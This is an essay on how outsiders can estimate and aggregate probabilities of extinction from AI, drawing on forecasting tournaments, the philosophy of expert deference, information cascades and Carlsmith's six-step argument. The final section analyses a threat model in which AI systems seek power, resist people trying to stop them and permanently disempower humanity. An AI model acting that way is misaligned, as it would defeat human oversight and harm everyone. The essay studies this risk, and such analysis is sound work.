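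Participants may also game a scheme like this deliberately. Lehmann describes an experiment with a related method, in which online workers played a simple game repeatedly and soon coordinated on false reports that paid better than true ones. Workers paid a flat fee were more honest. The experiment may exaggerate the danger, because the game made cheating unusually easy and telling the truth took no effort. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), two of whom designed the tournament, call such measures a "silver standard", to be trusted only where they have proved useful in predicting real outcomes. They also recommend giving forecasters practice with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds.

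### AI systems as forecasters

A non-specialist can now consult an AI system with a forecasting record. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on the website Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

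Other comparisons have had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. The comparison relied on superforecasts from 2024, which makes it less certain. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). At the time, bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest open to both bots and people.

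One critic thinks the ForecastBench results are less impressive than they look. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the current market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. A forecaster could therefore do very well on those questions by copying the price. Copying wouldn't help with human extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen, so a market price for it would mean very little.

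The bots' records are also for the wrong kind of question. According to Metaculus, typical questions in its spring contest were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. All the contest's questions had answers within months. In its standard instructions, Metaculus also tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sensible advice for car deliveries, but the same habit may have led the superforecasters to underestimate AI.

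Bots are easier than people to test on small probabilities, because they can quickly forecast a thousand unlikely events, which would exhaust a person. Testers would still have to wait for the outcomes, and the results would show only whether, on ordinary subjects, events that a bot gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, not whether its forecasts about superintelligence are well founded.

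### The questions due in 2030

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Several are about AI, including the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research and development, labor force participation in rich countries, and the share of the US economy from software and information services. Others cover global temperature, solar and wind power, hydrogen and carbon capture, major public health emergencies, and the use of nuclear weapons.

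The two groups clearly disagree on one of the AI questions, whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought it unlikely.

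## When is it rational to defer to people who know more?

Credentials and forecasting scores don't identify one group whose estimate of the probability of extinction an outsider should adopt. But most outsiders can name somebody who knows more about AI than they do, and they have to decide how far to move from their own estimate towards that person's.

### Treating someone as an expert

Philosophers have a rule for complete deference. A person treats someone as an expert on a subject if, for every claim A within it and every number x,

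P(A | the expert's credence in A is x) = x.

If a weather forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, a listener who defers to the forecaster gives it 60% too. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, connects deference with calibration, since anyone who copies a well-calibrated forecaster's numbers will be well calibrated too. Real experts aren't perfectly calibrated, but Roussos argues that copying them can still be worthwhile. The listener seldom knows which way the expert errs, and would usually do worse alone.

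A strict Bayesian would treat the expert's number as evidence like any other, and ask how likely the expert would be to give it if the event were going to happen and if it weren't. Roussos thinks this demands too much of real people, who don't have prior opinions about every number that every expert might give. The expert rule is a shortcut that ignores the listener's starting opinion, so it loses any useful information that opinion contained.

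*Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of expert to defer to: a database expert, who has more information, and an analyst expert, who is better at judging what the information supports. An engineer who has seen the test results of an unreleased AI model is a database expert. A superforecaster may have read only what any newspaper reader could, but may be an analyst expert who weighs it better.

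The difference matters when the listener knows something that the expert doesn't. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines a forecaster who gives rain a 5% chance, unaware that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener shouldn't copy the 5%, but can still rely on the forecaster's judgement by adopting the credence that the forecaster would have after hearing about the clouds. Elga calls someone treated this way a guru. If P′ is the guru's set of credences and X is the listener's extra information, the rule becomes

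P(A | the guru's credences are P′) = P′(A | X).

The superforecasters of 2022 gave their 0.38% estimate before ChatGPT existed, and a reader in late 2026 has seen four more years of AI progress. A reader who trusts their judgement should adopt the estimate they would give after seeing that progress. Unfortunately, working out that estimate takes some of the judgement that the reader hoped to rely on them for.

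Elga points out that complete deference is rarely reasonable, because some claims would make us doubt the expert rather than believe them. Few people would believe a forecaster who predicted a rain of eggplants. Many people probably react the same way to an estimate of a 99% chance of extinction from AI, but their sense of what is absurd comes from ordinary life and may be a poor guide to new technology.

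The exact rule also fails when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose Bob is 80% sure that he is the best judge of a subject. Anyone who assumes that he is, and then copies all his credences, ends up only 80% sure of that assumption. Dorst (2019), in *Modest epistemology*, develops a weaker principle called Trust for people who are rightly unsure whether they are thinking rationally. It formalises the idea that what the evidence supports is probably true. Similarly, a listener could use a hesitant expert's number as a guide without matching it exactly.

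### Peers and superiors

Deference is usually partial. Elga starts with the case of two equals. You count someone as a peer on a question if, before looking into it, you think the two of you are equally likely to be right if you disagree. On the equal-weight view, you should still think this once you do disagree, even if your own reasoning seems better to you.

The argument for this uses an example in which you and a friend judge the winners of a long series of horse races. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident in your own verdict whenever you disagreed. After 100 disagreements, without having seen any official results, you would believe that you had been right about 70 times and your friend about 30, and conclude that you were the better judge. But you would have learned only that you disagreed, which can't be evidence that you are the better judge.

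By the same argument, you should give more than equal weight to the view of someone who knows more than you. If you thought beforehand that a specialist would be right in nine out of ten disagreements with you, then when you disagree, you should be 90% confident that the specialist is right. If you split the difference instead, you would be treating yourself as the specialist's equal without any evidence that you are.

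The circumstances of a disagreement can change these odds. If you calculate that your share of a modest dinner is $28 and your friend says $280, you can reasonably favour your own answer, because you would have expected an answer that looks insane to be wrong. But if your friend finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has been wrong in about half of such disputes, your chance of being right is back to 50%. Pessimists and sceptics about AI often find each other's estimates absurd, so that impression gives neither side much reason to favour its own estimate.

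Elga accepts that the view gives less guidance in disputes that involve many connected questions. His example is two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion and needn't give Beth's opinion equal weight. She could try to set all those opinions aside, but then she would have no basis for judging Beth's reliability in ethics. So in practice, people will defer most to those who already share their views on related questions.

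Two eminent AI researchers who disagree can each stand by their own view partly because each can point to what they see as the other's mistakes about how AI works. A newcomer has few worked-out opinions on those questions, and so has much less justification for disagreeing with both of them.

### Lewis's case for modesty

Gregory Lewis took the idea further in his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He holds that in nearly all cases, a person's all-things-considered credence should follow the balance of opinion among their peers and superiors, with their own conviction counting for no more than that of any one peer.

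In Lewis's example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is equally good at identifying trees and has heard all the same arguments, is 40% sure. An outsider, Oliver, knows only their credences and that they are peers. Oliver should settle on 60%, because he has no reason to favour either. Lewis argues that Adam should do the same. Adam has reasons that Oliver lacks, but they have already produced his 80%, so he would be counting them twice if he used them again to pull the average back towards himself.

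Averaging guesses helps more as the number of people grows. If ten people guess independently and share no bias, the error of their average is typically about a third of one person's error, and with a hundred people it is a tenth. Lewis compares an amateur's brain to a sundial and experts' brains to an atomic clock. On this analogy, amateurs who know the experts' estimate have no reason to adjust it toward their own guesses.

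As a practical rule, Lewis suggests finding the people most likely to know, believing them if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't. People who think they have a reason to dismiss the experts should ask themselves "How are you better?" For example, economists may have ideological biases, but amateurs are likely to have them too and usually know less economics.

Lewis's symmetry argument is hard to fault for true peers, but it doesn't establish how much less weight an amateur's view should get than an expert's. A sundial is nearly useless beside an atomic clock because the clock's error is so much smaller. Nobody has measured the specialists' error on extinction, so we can't use it to set the weights.

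### How much weight one's own estimate deserves

We can work out the best weight from the sizes of the two errors. Let t be the log-odds of extinction that an ideal reasoner would reach from all the evidence now available. A non-specialist's estimate is t + u and an expert's is t + v, where u and v are their errors. (We measure errors against t rather than the outcome because extinction either happens or doesn't.) Suppose both errors average zero, their typical sizes are s for the non-specialist and e for the expert, and the correlation between them is r.

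If the non-specialist puts a weight w on their own estimate and 1 − w on the expert's, the combined error is wu + (1 − w)v. Its average square is

w²s² + (1 − w)²e² + 2w(1 − w)rse.

To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, set its derivative with respect to w to zero:

ws² − (1 − w)e² + (1 − 2w)rse = 0,

which gives

w = (e² − rse)/(s² + e² − 2rse).

For two peers, s equals e, and the best weight is one half whatever the correlation, which matches the equal-weight view. If their errors are identical, the weights don't matter. For unequal errors, the table shows the best weight on oneself when the expert's typical error is 1.

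| Own typical error | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 23% | 14% |
| 2 | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 1% | below zero |

A non-specialist whose errors are twice as large as the expert's, and independent of them, should give their own estimate 20% of the weight and the expert's 80%. If the non-specialist's estimate is 0.01% and the expert's is 3%, the weighted average on the log-odds scale is just under 1%.

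Keeping that 20% reduces the typical error only slightly, from 1 for copying the expert to about 0.89. If the non-specialist treated the expert as a peer and gave both opinions equal weight, the error would be 1.12, which is worse than copying the expert.

If the non-specialist's errors are correlated with the expert's, the non-specialist's estimate should get even less weight, because an estimate that shares the expert's mistakes adds little. When the correlation r is 0.5 and the non-specialist's error is twice the expert's, the estimate should get no weight. At higher correlations the best weight is negative, because the non-specialist's estimate mostly exaggerates the expert's mistake, and moving away from it helps correct that mistake. Nobody knows r well enough to use a negative weight. But most of what an outsider knows about AI risk comes from specialists' books, interviews and posts,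 so the correlation with at least some specialists is probably high.

Earlier surveys give a rough idea of s and e. The public's two medians for extinction from AI, 2% and 1 in 30 million, are almost 6 units apart in base-10 log-odds, so at least one of them is wrong by nearly 3. The spread of the AI specialists' answers in the 2022 tournament suggests a typical error of about 1 or more, where an error of 1 means the odds are wrong by a factor of ten. If the public's error is 3, the specialists' is 1, and the two are independent, an ordinary member of the public should give their own estimate about 10% of the weight.

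### If the experts share a bias

The formula's assumption most likely to fail is that the expert's errors average zero. The spread of specialists' estimates measures how much they disagree, but not whether they are all too high or all too low. Since people's fears about AI may influence which part of the field they join, a whole group's estimates could easily be wrong in the same direction.

Suppose the experts' estimates are all off by a further 2 units, in a direction the outsider doesn't know. An expert's average squared error is then 1² + 2² = 5, compared with 4 for an outsider whose typical error is 2. If the outsider doesn't share the bias, the best weight on their own estimate rises from 20% to 56%. Averaging 100 experts would remove nearly all of their independent error but none of the shared bias, so the outsider should still keep about half the weight on their own estimate.

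Experts may share a bias, but that gives outsiders less reason to trust their own estimates than it seems to. An outsider who learned about AI from those experts will have picked up the same bias, and no weighting of the two estimates can remove it. Outsiders also have biases of their own, such as a feeling that anything resembling a film plot can't happen. If outsiders know which way the experts lean, they should correct the experts' estimate before combining it with their own. If they don't know, they have to judge whether the shared bias is large compared with their own likely error.

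### Can an outsider tell that a field is wrong?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017, is the best-known attack on modesty. Yudkowsky argues that institutions can be wrong in predictable ways, because the people who could correct a mistake may gain nothing by doing so. His main example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed had kept money too tight for years at enormous cost to the country. The bank's officials didn't bear that cost, so their seniority was weak evidence that their policy was right.

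Yudkowsky also thinks that modest people ask how often those who claim to know better are right, and ignore evidence that distinguishes the case in front of them. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and dreamers usually believe they are awake. By the same reasoning, a person who is awake should be only about 67% sure of it. But someone who is awake has evidence that a dreamer lacks, and should use it. Likewise, someone who has studied the common errors of reasoning and practised avoiding them should take that into account when judging their own reliability.

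This seems right, but a modest person can agree, because Elga's view already takes into account anything you know about the circumstances of a disagreement. Most outsiders, however, have no such evidence that they are unusually reliable about AI.

Yudkowsky asked one advocate of modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most people do. The advocate replied, "Just no," which Yudkowsky took as proof that modest people trust their own judgement when it suits them. Lewis answers more consistently, putting the probability of God's existence at about 10%. He discounts the number of believers because they didn't reach their belief independently, and notes that better-informed people are more often atheists, though some very able people do believe. This requires several judgements about whose views count and how independent they are, and Lewis admits that at some point such judgements start to resemble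 an opinion on the question itself.

Yudkowsky does not reject all deference either. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with something because of what one has already put into it), against the advice of a colleague, Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise one and see what happened. The lesson failed. He concluded from this that her judgement in such disagreements was at least as good as his, and he became much more reluctant to disagree with her.

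Whole fields have been wrong. Lewis mentions psychology before its replication crisis, when researchers found that many published results didn't hold up. But to beat a field, an outsider has to recognise its mistakes without also rejecting many of its correct claims. Suppose a field is wrong about 10 of its 100 settled claims, and a talented critic objects to 8 of those 10 but also to 18 of the 90 that are right. Only 8 of the critic's 26 objections, or 31%, are correct. The objections are valuable, since they raise the chance of an error from 10% to 31%, but the field is still more likely to be right about any claim the critic disputes.

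If the field is wrong about 50 of the 100 claims, the same critic makes 40 correct objections and 10 mistaken ones, so 80% of the objections are correct. The case for deferring therefore depends on how often the field is wrong about questions of this kind. It is weaker for extinction than for medicine or physics, because specialists have no record of extinction forecasts checked against outcomes.

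It also matters which field an outsider asks. Lewis describes astronomers who thought space travel infeasible. They agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but weren't experts on whether anyone could build a rocket to produce it. Anyone who deferred to the astronomers on feasibility was relying on experts in a different part of the problem. Lewis suggests people could use their own judgement to work out how the parts of a question fit together, and defer on each part to those who know it best.

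AI is an awkward subject for Lewis because, in the discussion that followed his essay, he credited Yudkowsky's circle with a big win against conventional opinion on AI. That is a reason to listen to contrarians on this subject, though not to adopt their numbers. It is also easier than it was in 2017 for an outsider to take the worry about AI seriously without rejecting the experts, because some of the most eminent researchers now share it.

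### Does modesty defeat itself?

Most philosophers who study disagreement don't accept anything as strong as Lewis's view, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and become less modest. Weatherson raises the same problem for the equal-weight view, which is also disputed. If a follower of that view meets a peer who believes that people should stand firm when they disagree, the follower has to become less confident in the equal-weight view, and so doubt whether that concession was right.

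Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concludes that views give incoherent advice if they recommend moving toward the opinions of people who disagree with you on every subject, including disagreement itself. He recommends doing so on many subjects, but not on disagreement. Lewis makes a similar exception, which he calls inelegant, and adds that many other theories have problems when applied to themselves. He also suspects that some opponents are defending people's right to keep their own opinions, not claiming that keeping them makes people more accurate.

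Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, finds it hard to justify exempting a theory of modesty from the doubt it recommends. A philosopher who doubts their own theories because clever people disagree with them has just as much reason to doubt their theory of modesty. Christensen argues that a person can doubt the theory and still reasonably go on behaving modestly.

In one example, a student is 95% sure of her answer to a puzzle in decision theory, then drops to 75% after learning that over a fifth of specialists reject that answer. Some older students then persuade her that rational people trust their own minds and ignore evidence that they might be mistaken. By that standard, her 75% is irrational. But she has learned nothing new about the puzzle, and nothing to suggest that the specialists' disagreement is less informative than she thought, so she has no reason to return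 to 95%.

People should usually change their minds when they get evidence that they are being irrational. For example, someone who does a calculation and then learns that they are short of oxygen, which makes people confident of wrong answers, should doubt the result. Christensen's explanation is that the lack of oxygen makes an error more likely, while failing to meet the older students' standard doesn't.

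If Christensen is right, a non-specialist can defer without first settling the philosophy of disagreement, as long as they have reason to think specialists' errors are smaller than their own. The objection is still a reason not to treat modesty as beyond doubt, or to share Lewis's confidence that it should apply in nearly every case.

### When experts differ by a factor of a hundred

The expert rule gives no answer when two experts disagree. If one puts the probability of extinction at 10% and the other at 0.1%, nobody can adopt both numbers. Roussos points out that deferring to each expert in turn doesn't help, because the listener ends up with whichever number they heard last. Hearing the experts in the opposite order would change the listener's probability by a factor of 100.

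Lewis's advice to have little confidence in any answer doesn't mean moving to 50%. Both experts give far lower numbers, and being unsure which to trust is no reason to adopt a high one. If a listener thinks that exactly one expert deserves complete deference, and that each is equally likely to be the one, their credence should be the plain average, 5.05%. If they think instead that both experts are making errors of similar size in log-odds, the equal-weight formula gives about 1%. So even a listener who gives the two experts equal weight, and their own opinion none, has to choose a rule for combining the experts' estimates.

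The disagreement also limits how accurate the experts can be. Their estimates are about 2 units apart in log-odds, so their typical error must be at least 1, whatever the right answer is. A non-specialist who had assumed that the specialists were accurate to within a factor of two should raise e and give their own estimate somewhat more weight than before. But they should usually raise s as well, because if specialists can be wrong by a factor of ten, an amateur can probably be wrong by more.

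## What is lost if everyone defers?

Deferring works for one person because other people have done some thinking of their own. When most of them defer too, each may still benefit, but their opinions reflect less independent thinking and are therefore less useful to anyone who relies on them.

### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) provides the standard model of this problem. People decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be a good or a bad idea. Each person has a private clue that points the right way with probability p, and sees what earlier people chose but not their clues. Suppose p is 70% and the choice is whether to take the danger from AI seriously.

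Ann goes first and follows her clue. Bob infers her clue from her choice. If his own clue agrees with hers, he makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose Ann and Bob both take the danger seriously. Carol knows that Ann's clue pointed that way and that Bob's probably did, so the odds are about 3 to 1 that they are right. A contrary clue of her own would only lower the odds to about 1.3 to 1, so she agrees with them whatever her clue is. Dan, who is next, therefore learns nothing about her clue from her choice. He is in the same position as Carol, so he also agrees, and so does everyone after him.

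This is an informational cascade, and it starts even though everyone reasons correctly. With clues that are 70% accurate, there is a 79% chance that a cascade begins after only two people, and about a 25% chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer. People late in the line are therefore right about 75% of the time, only slightly more often than the 70% they would manage alone. If they could see one another's clues, they would eventually be right almost every time. Even when a thousand people agree, their agreement is only 3 to 1 evidence for their choice.

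A slightly better-informed leader can make the group less accurate. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) that if Ann's clue is even a little more reliable than everyone else's, Bob and all the others will follow her, whatever their own clues suggest. If her clue is 71% accurate, the whole group is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones.

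Full cascades are less likely when people report probabilities, because a small difference in someone's evidence can appear as a small difference in their number. But readers have to work out how much of each number came from earlier ones. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, model people who treat every earlier answer as if it reflected only that person's evidence. The third person counts the first person's evidence twice, once directly and once through the second person. The fourth counts it four times and the tenth 256 times. In simulations of their main example, the group became completely confident of the wrong answer 11% of the time.

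*An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2015) found that real people make this mistake too. Each of 168 students in London received a private number and tried to report the sum of everyone's numbers so far. When they answered one at a time, they only had to add their own number to the previous answer, and 75% did. In another version, four people answered at once in each round. Each second-round answer already included all four numbers from the first round, so people in the third round had to add up the second-round answers and subtract three times the first-round ones. Most didn't subtract anything. On average, participants in this version would have earned more by ignoring everyone else.

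The debate about AI is more like the second version, because many specialists publish estimates after reading the same few predecessors.

### When people see one another's guesses

The best-known experiment on this is by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for being close. Between attempts, the students saw the group's average for two questions, everybody's answers for two, and nothing for the other two.

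The groups' first guesses often gave a good estimate when combined in the right way. For example, the true number of murders was 198, and the geometric mean of the guesses (their average on a logarithmic scale) was 174. The plain average was 838 because a few people guessed far too high.

Once the students could see other people's guesses, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined answer became hardly any more accurate. The true answer also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range, which made the range a worse guide for an outsider.

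However, the individual students did improve. For any group,

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the answers.

If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the individuals' errors must have fallen on average. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* found this kind of improvement in an online game where groups of six estimated proportions. As players saw one another's answers, the median player's error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8, on a scale of 0 to 100. Each student in Zurich had a good reason to look at the others' answers, but this gave almost no benefit to somebody who consulted the whole group afterwards.

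The title of the Zurich study looks too sweeping in light of its own results and later work. Lorenz and colleagues report that the groups' error fell slightly, probably because most guesses were too low and the higher plain average drew them up. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to argue that whether social influence helps or harms a crowd depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd is to begin with.

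In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that groups in which some members had more influence than others did better when a few of the first guesses were enormous, but worse when the guesses were more evenly spread. Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are very uneven, so some deference might improve their mean. But a reader can limit the effect of a few extreme estimates by taking the median, which doesn't require anyone to defer.

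### A crowd in which everyone defers a little

In a simple model of partial deference, people speak in turn, and each reports

D × (average of the earlier reports) + (1 − D) × (own observation),

where D is the weight they give to the crowd. The first person has nobody to defer to and simply reports their own observation.

Suppose D is 80%, the first person's own estimate of some risk is 20%, and everyone else's is 5%. The second person reports 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. The average of the two reports is 18.5%, so the third person reports 15.8%. After a hundred people, the average is still 11.4%, whereas it would have been 5.15% if nobody had deferred.

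The first observation fades slowly because the nth report makes up 1/n of the new average, but only a fraction 1 − D of that report is new. After n reports, the first observation's share of the average is

(1 − (1 − D)/2) × (1 − (1 − D)/3) × … × (1 − (1 − D)/n).

The table gives the results for a hundred people whose observations are independent, unbiased and equally good, with a typical error of 1.

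| D | First person's share of the average | First five people's share | Typical error of the group's average | Typical error of the hundredth person's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 11% | 23% | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 43% | 56% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 66% | 75% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

If everyone gives the crowd 80% of the weight, the hundredth person's error is less than half what it would be if nobody deferred, but the error in the group's average is more than four times as large. Unlike in a cascade, the average still approaches the truth as more people join, but it would take about 160,000 people deferring this much to match the accuracy of a hundred who don't defer.

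A group also has trouble avoiding this outcome, because deferring improves a person's estimate most when nobody else defers. If the other 99 people report their own observations, the hundredth can reduce their error from 1 to about 0.1 by copying the average.

The model exaggerates the harm if the first people to speak are the best informed, since their views should then get more weight. Some early writers on AI risk had thought about it longer than most who came later. But they get the extra weight for being early, whether or not they are more accurate.

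### Whose opinions do the published estimates contain?

A reader who averages published p(doom) estimates is averaging reports like these without knowing D. Some figures, like Hinton's 10 to 20%, already include other people's views, so the reader may count the most influential opinions many times.

Most of the evidence about who defers to whom concerns timelines, or forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive, which strongly affect estimates of extinction by a given date. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* suggests that people may be treating one another's dates as independent when nearly all of them come from the same ten or so people, and that the same is probably true of p(doom). One commenter recalls more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to pass some milestone. When asked why, they cited smart people they trusted, and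 the commenter eventually traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, but everyone who repeated it was still relying on one source.

*Deference on AI timelines* reports a survey that followed the post in October 2022. Ninety-one users of two forums where people discuss AI risk named the three people they deferred to most on timelines. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on the question for Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments, so someone who consulted all three would have learned less than it seemed.

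Anyone could answer the survey, so it doesn't show how common deference is among AI safety researchers. It probably also understates deference on the forums. A commenter suspected that people like to think they have worked things out for themselves, even in an anonymous survey, and some of the people named less often may themselves have deferred to Cotra or Yudkowsky.

### Reporting two numbers

The usual remedy is to report an independent impression and an all-things-considered estimate separately. Other people can then combine the independent impressions without counting anyone's view twice, while each person uses the all-things-considered estimate for their own decisions. Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, recommends keeping track of both and being comfortable stating the independent impression even when the two differ. Owen Cotton-Barratt has catalogued the kinds of deference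 common among effective altruists. The post on timelines contains a request that people name whoever they are deferring to.

Even Lewis, who wants people to defer almost completely, thinks a community benefits when some members pursue ideas the experts reject. In his view, they can work as if such an idea were right, as long as their all-things-considered credence still follows the experts.

It is often hard to separate a person's own estimate from one that defers to others. A forecaster commenting on Toby Ord's essay *broad timelines* usually gives probabilities close to a personal, non-deferring view to avoid cascades of deference, but says this view came from talking to a wide range of people, whose influence is hard to remove completely. People can also defer without noticing. They may believe that a technical argument from someone they admire persuaded them, when they would have rejected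 the same argument from a stranger.

Reporting two numbers prevents people from counting an opinion twice, but independent impressions can still share mistakes, because they may all rest on an argument everyone has heard.

Organisers can avoid some of these problems by collecting estimates before people talk to one another, as those of the 2022 tournament did.

### What a copied number leaves out

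Someone who copies an expert's 3% estimate of extinction risk doesn't learn what would change it. Suppose the expert thinks superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving this century, and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does. If new results raise the first probability to 60%, the expert's estimate doubles to 6%. Someone who knows only the 3% can't tell how the news should change it, and has to wait for the expert to publish a new estimate.

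One commenter on the timelines post describes people as "destructively deferring" when they throw away their own model to adopt a number that may be only slightly more accurate. They could instead keep the model and use the expert's number for decisions, although the commenter admits that the two tend to blend over time.

Newcomers who understand the question can also explain their estimate, and their reasoning can be useful to other people even when the estimate isn't. If someone says they think extinction is unlikely because governments would react in time, a listener can look for cases in which governments reacted too late or not at all. If they only say that a famous researcher thinks so, the listener can do little except ask about the researcher.

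### Does a layperson have to think independently?

The group loses very little when a typical layperson defers. Suppose a hundred experts have independent errors with a typical size of 1, so that their average has an error of 0.1. Adding the estimate of a layperson whose typical error is 3, with the best possible weight, would reduce this to about 0.09994. A million laypeople could add a great deal if their errors were independent, but those errors are mostly not independent.

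The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues that experts' agreement is more reliable when each has judged the evidence separately, which benefits the laypeople who rely on it. An expert might therefore have a duty to form an independent view even if deferring to colleagues would make that expert more accurate. The argument doesn't apply to laypeople, because few others rely on their opinions, but it does apply to a journalist or politician whose estimate thousands of people may repeat.

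A layperson should still avoid presenting a borrowed number as their own. The post on timelines gives examples of honest answers, including "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to". People answering a survey should be especially careful, because readers will probably treat each answer as a separate opinion.

Some people who know little about AI have private information about part of the question. An official who has managed an epidemic may know how quickly governments act on a warning, and an engineer at a power company may know how long a city could cope without electricity. They would add more to the debate by explaining this than by giving their own probability of extinction.

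## Can an outsider build an estimate by breaking the question into steps?

Forecasters often split a hard question into steps, estimate the probability of each one and multiply the results. An official who knows how quickly governments act on a warning can use that knowledge to judge one step, such as whether governments would react in time once an AI had done serious damage, but can't turn it directly into a probability of extinction.

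### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known example for AI is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe (not necessarily extinction) by 2070 in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity.

The argument is about systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Power helps with almost any aim, so a system like this with the wrong aim would have a reason to seek power and to resist anyone who tried to stop it.

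Carlsmith gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
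5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the steps, so a reader can't tell which of them had changed.

Carlsmith found the third step especially hard to judge. Training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should expose many faults. But a company could misjudge its own system, or knowingly release a dangerous one because a competitor was about to do the same. On the fifth step, he points out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of losing control of the world.

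He also warns readers not to take the result too seriously. When he used the lowest and highest figures he found plausible for each step, the final probability ranged from 0.1% to 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Someone who wants the probability of extinction can replace the last step with the probability that a takeover leads to extinction. The probabilities of the first five steps multiply to 5.4%. If the new last step is about 25%, as Ryan Greenblatt thinks, the result is about 1.4%.

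### The same steps in other hands

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review a draft, and twelve of the reviews are public. Most of the reviewers gave a probability for every step. Even Neel Nanda, who elsewhere declined to give an interviewer a number, estimated all six and got 9% overall. The overall estimates ranged from one in five million (David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares), with a median of about 3%.

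Open Philanthropy also funded a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters. The superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another's views, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. The table compares their medians with Carlsmith's figures and with those of five reviewers, including the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland and the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

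| | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall, by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
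| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
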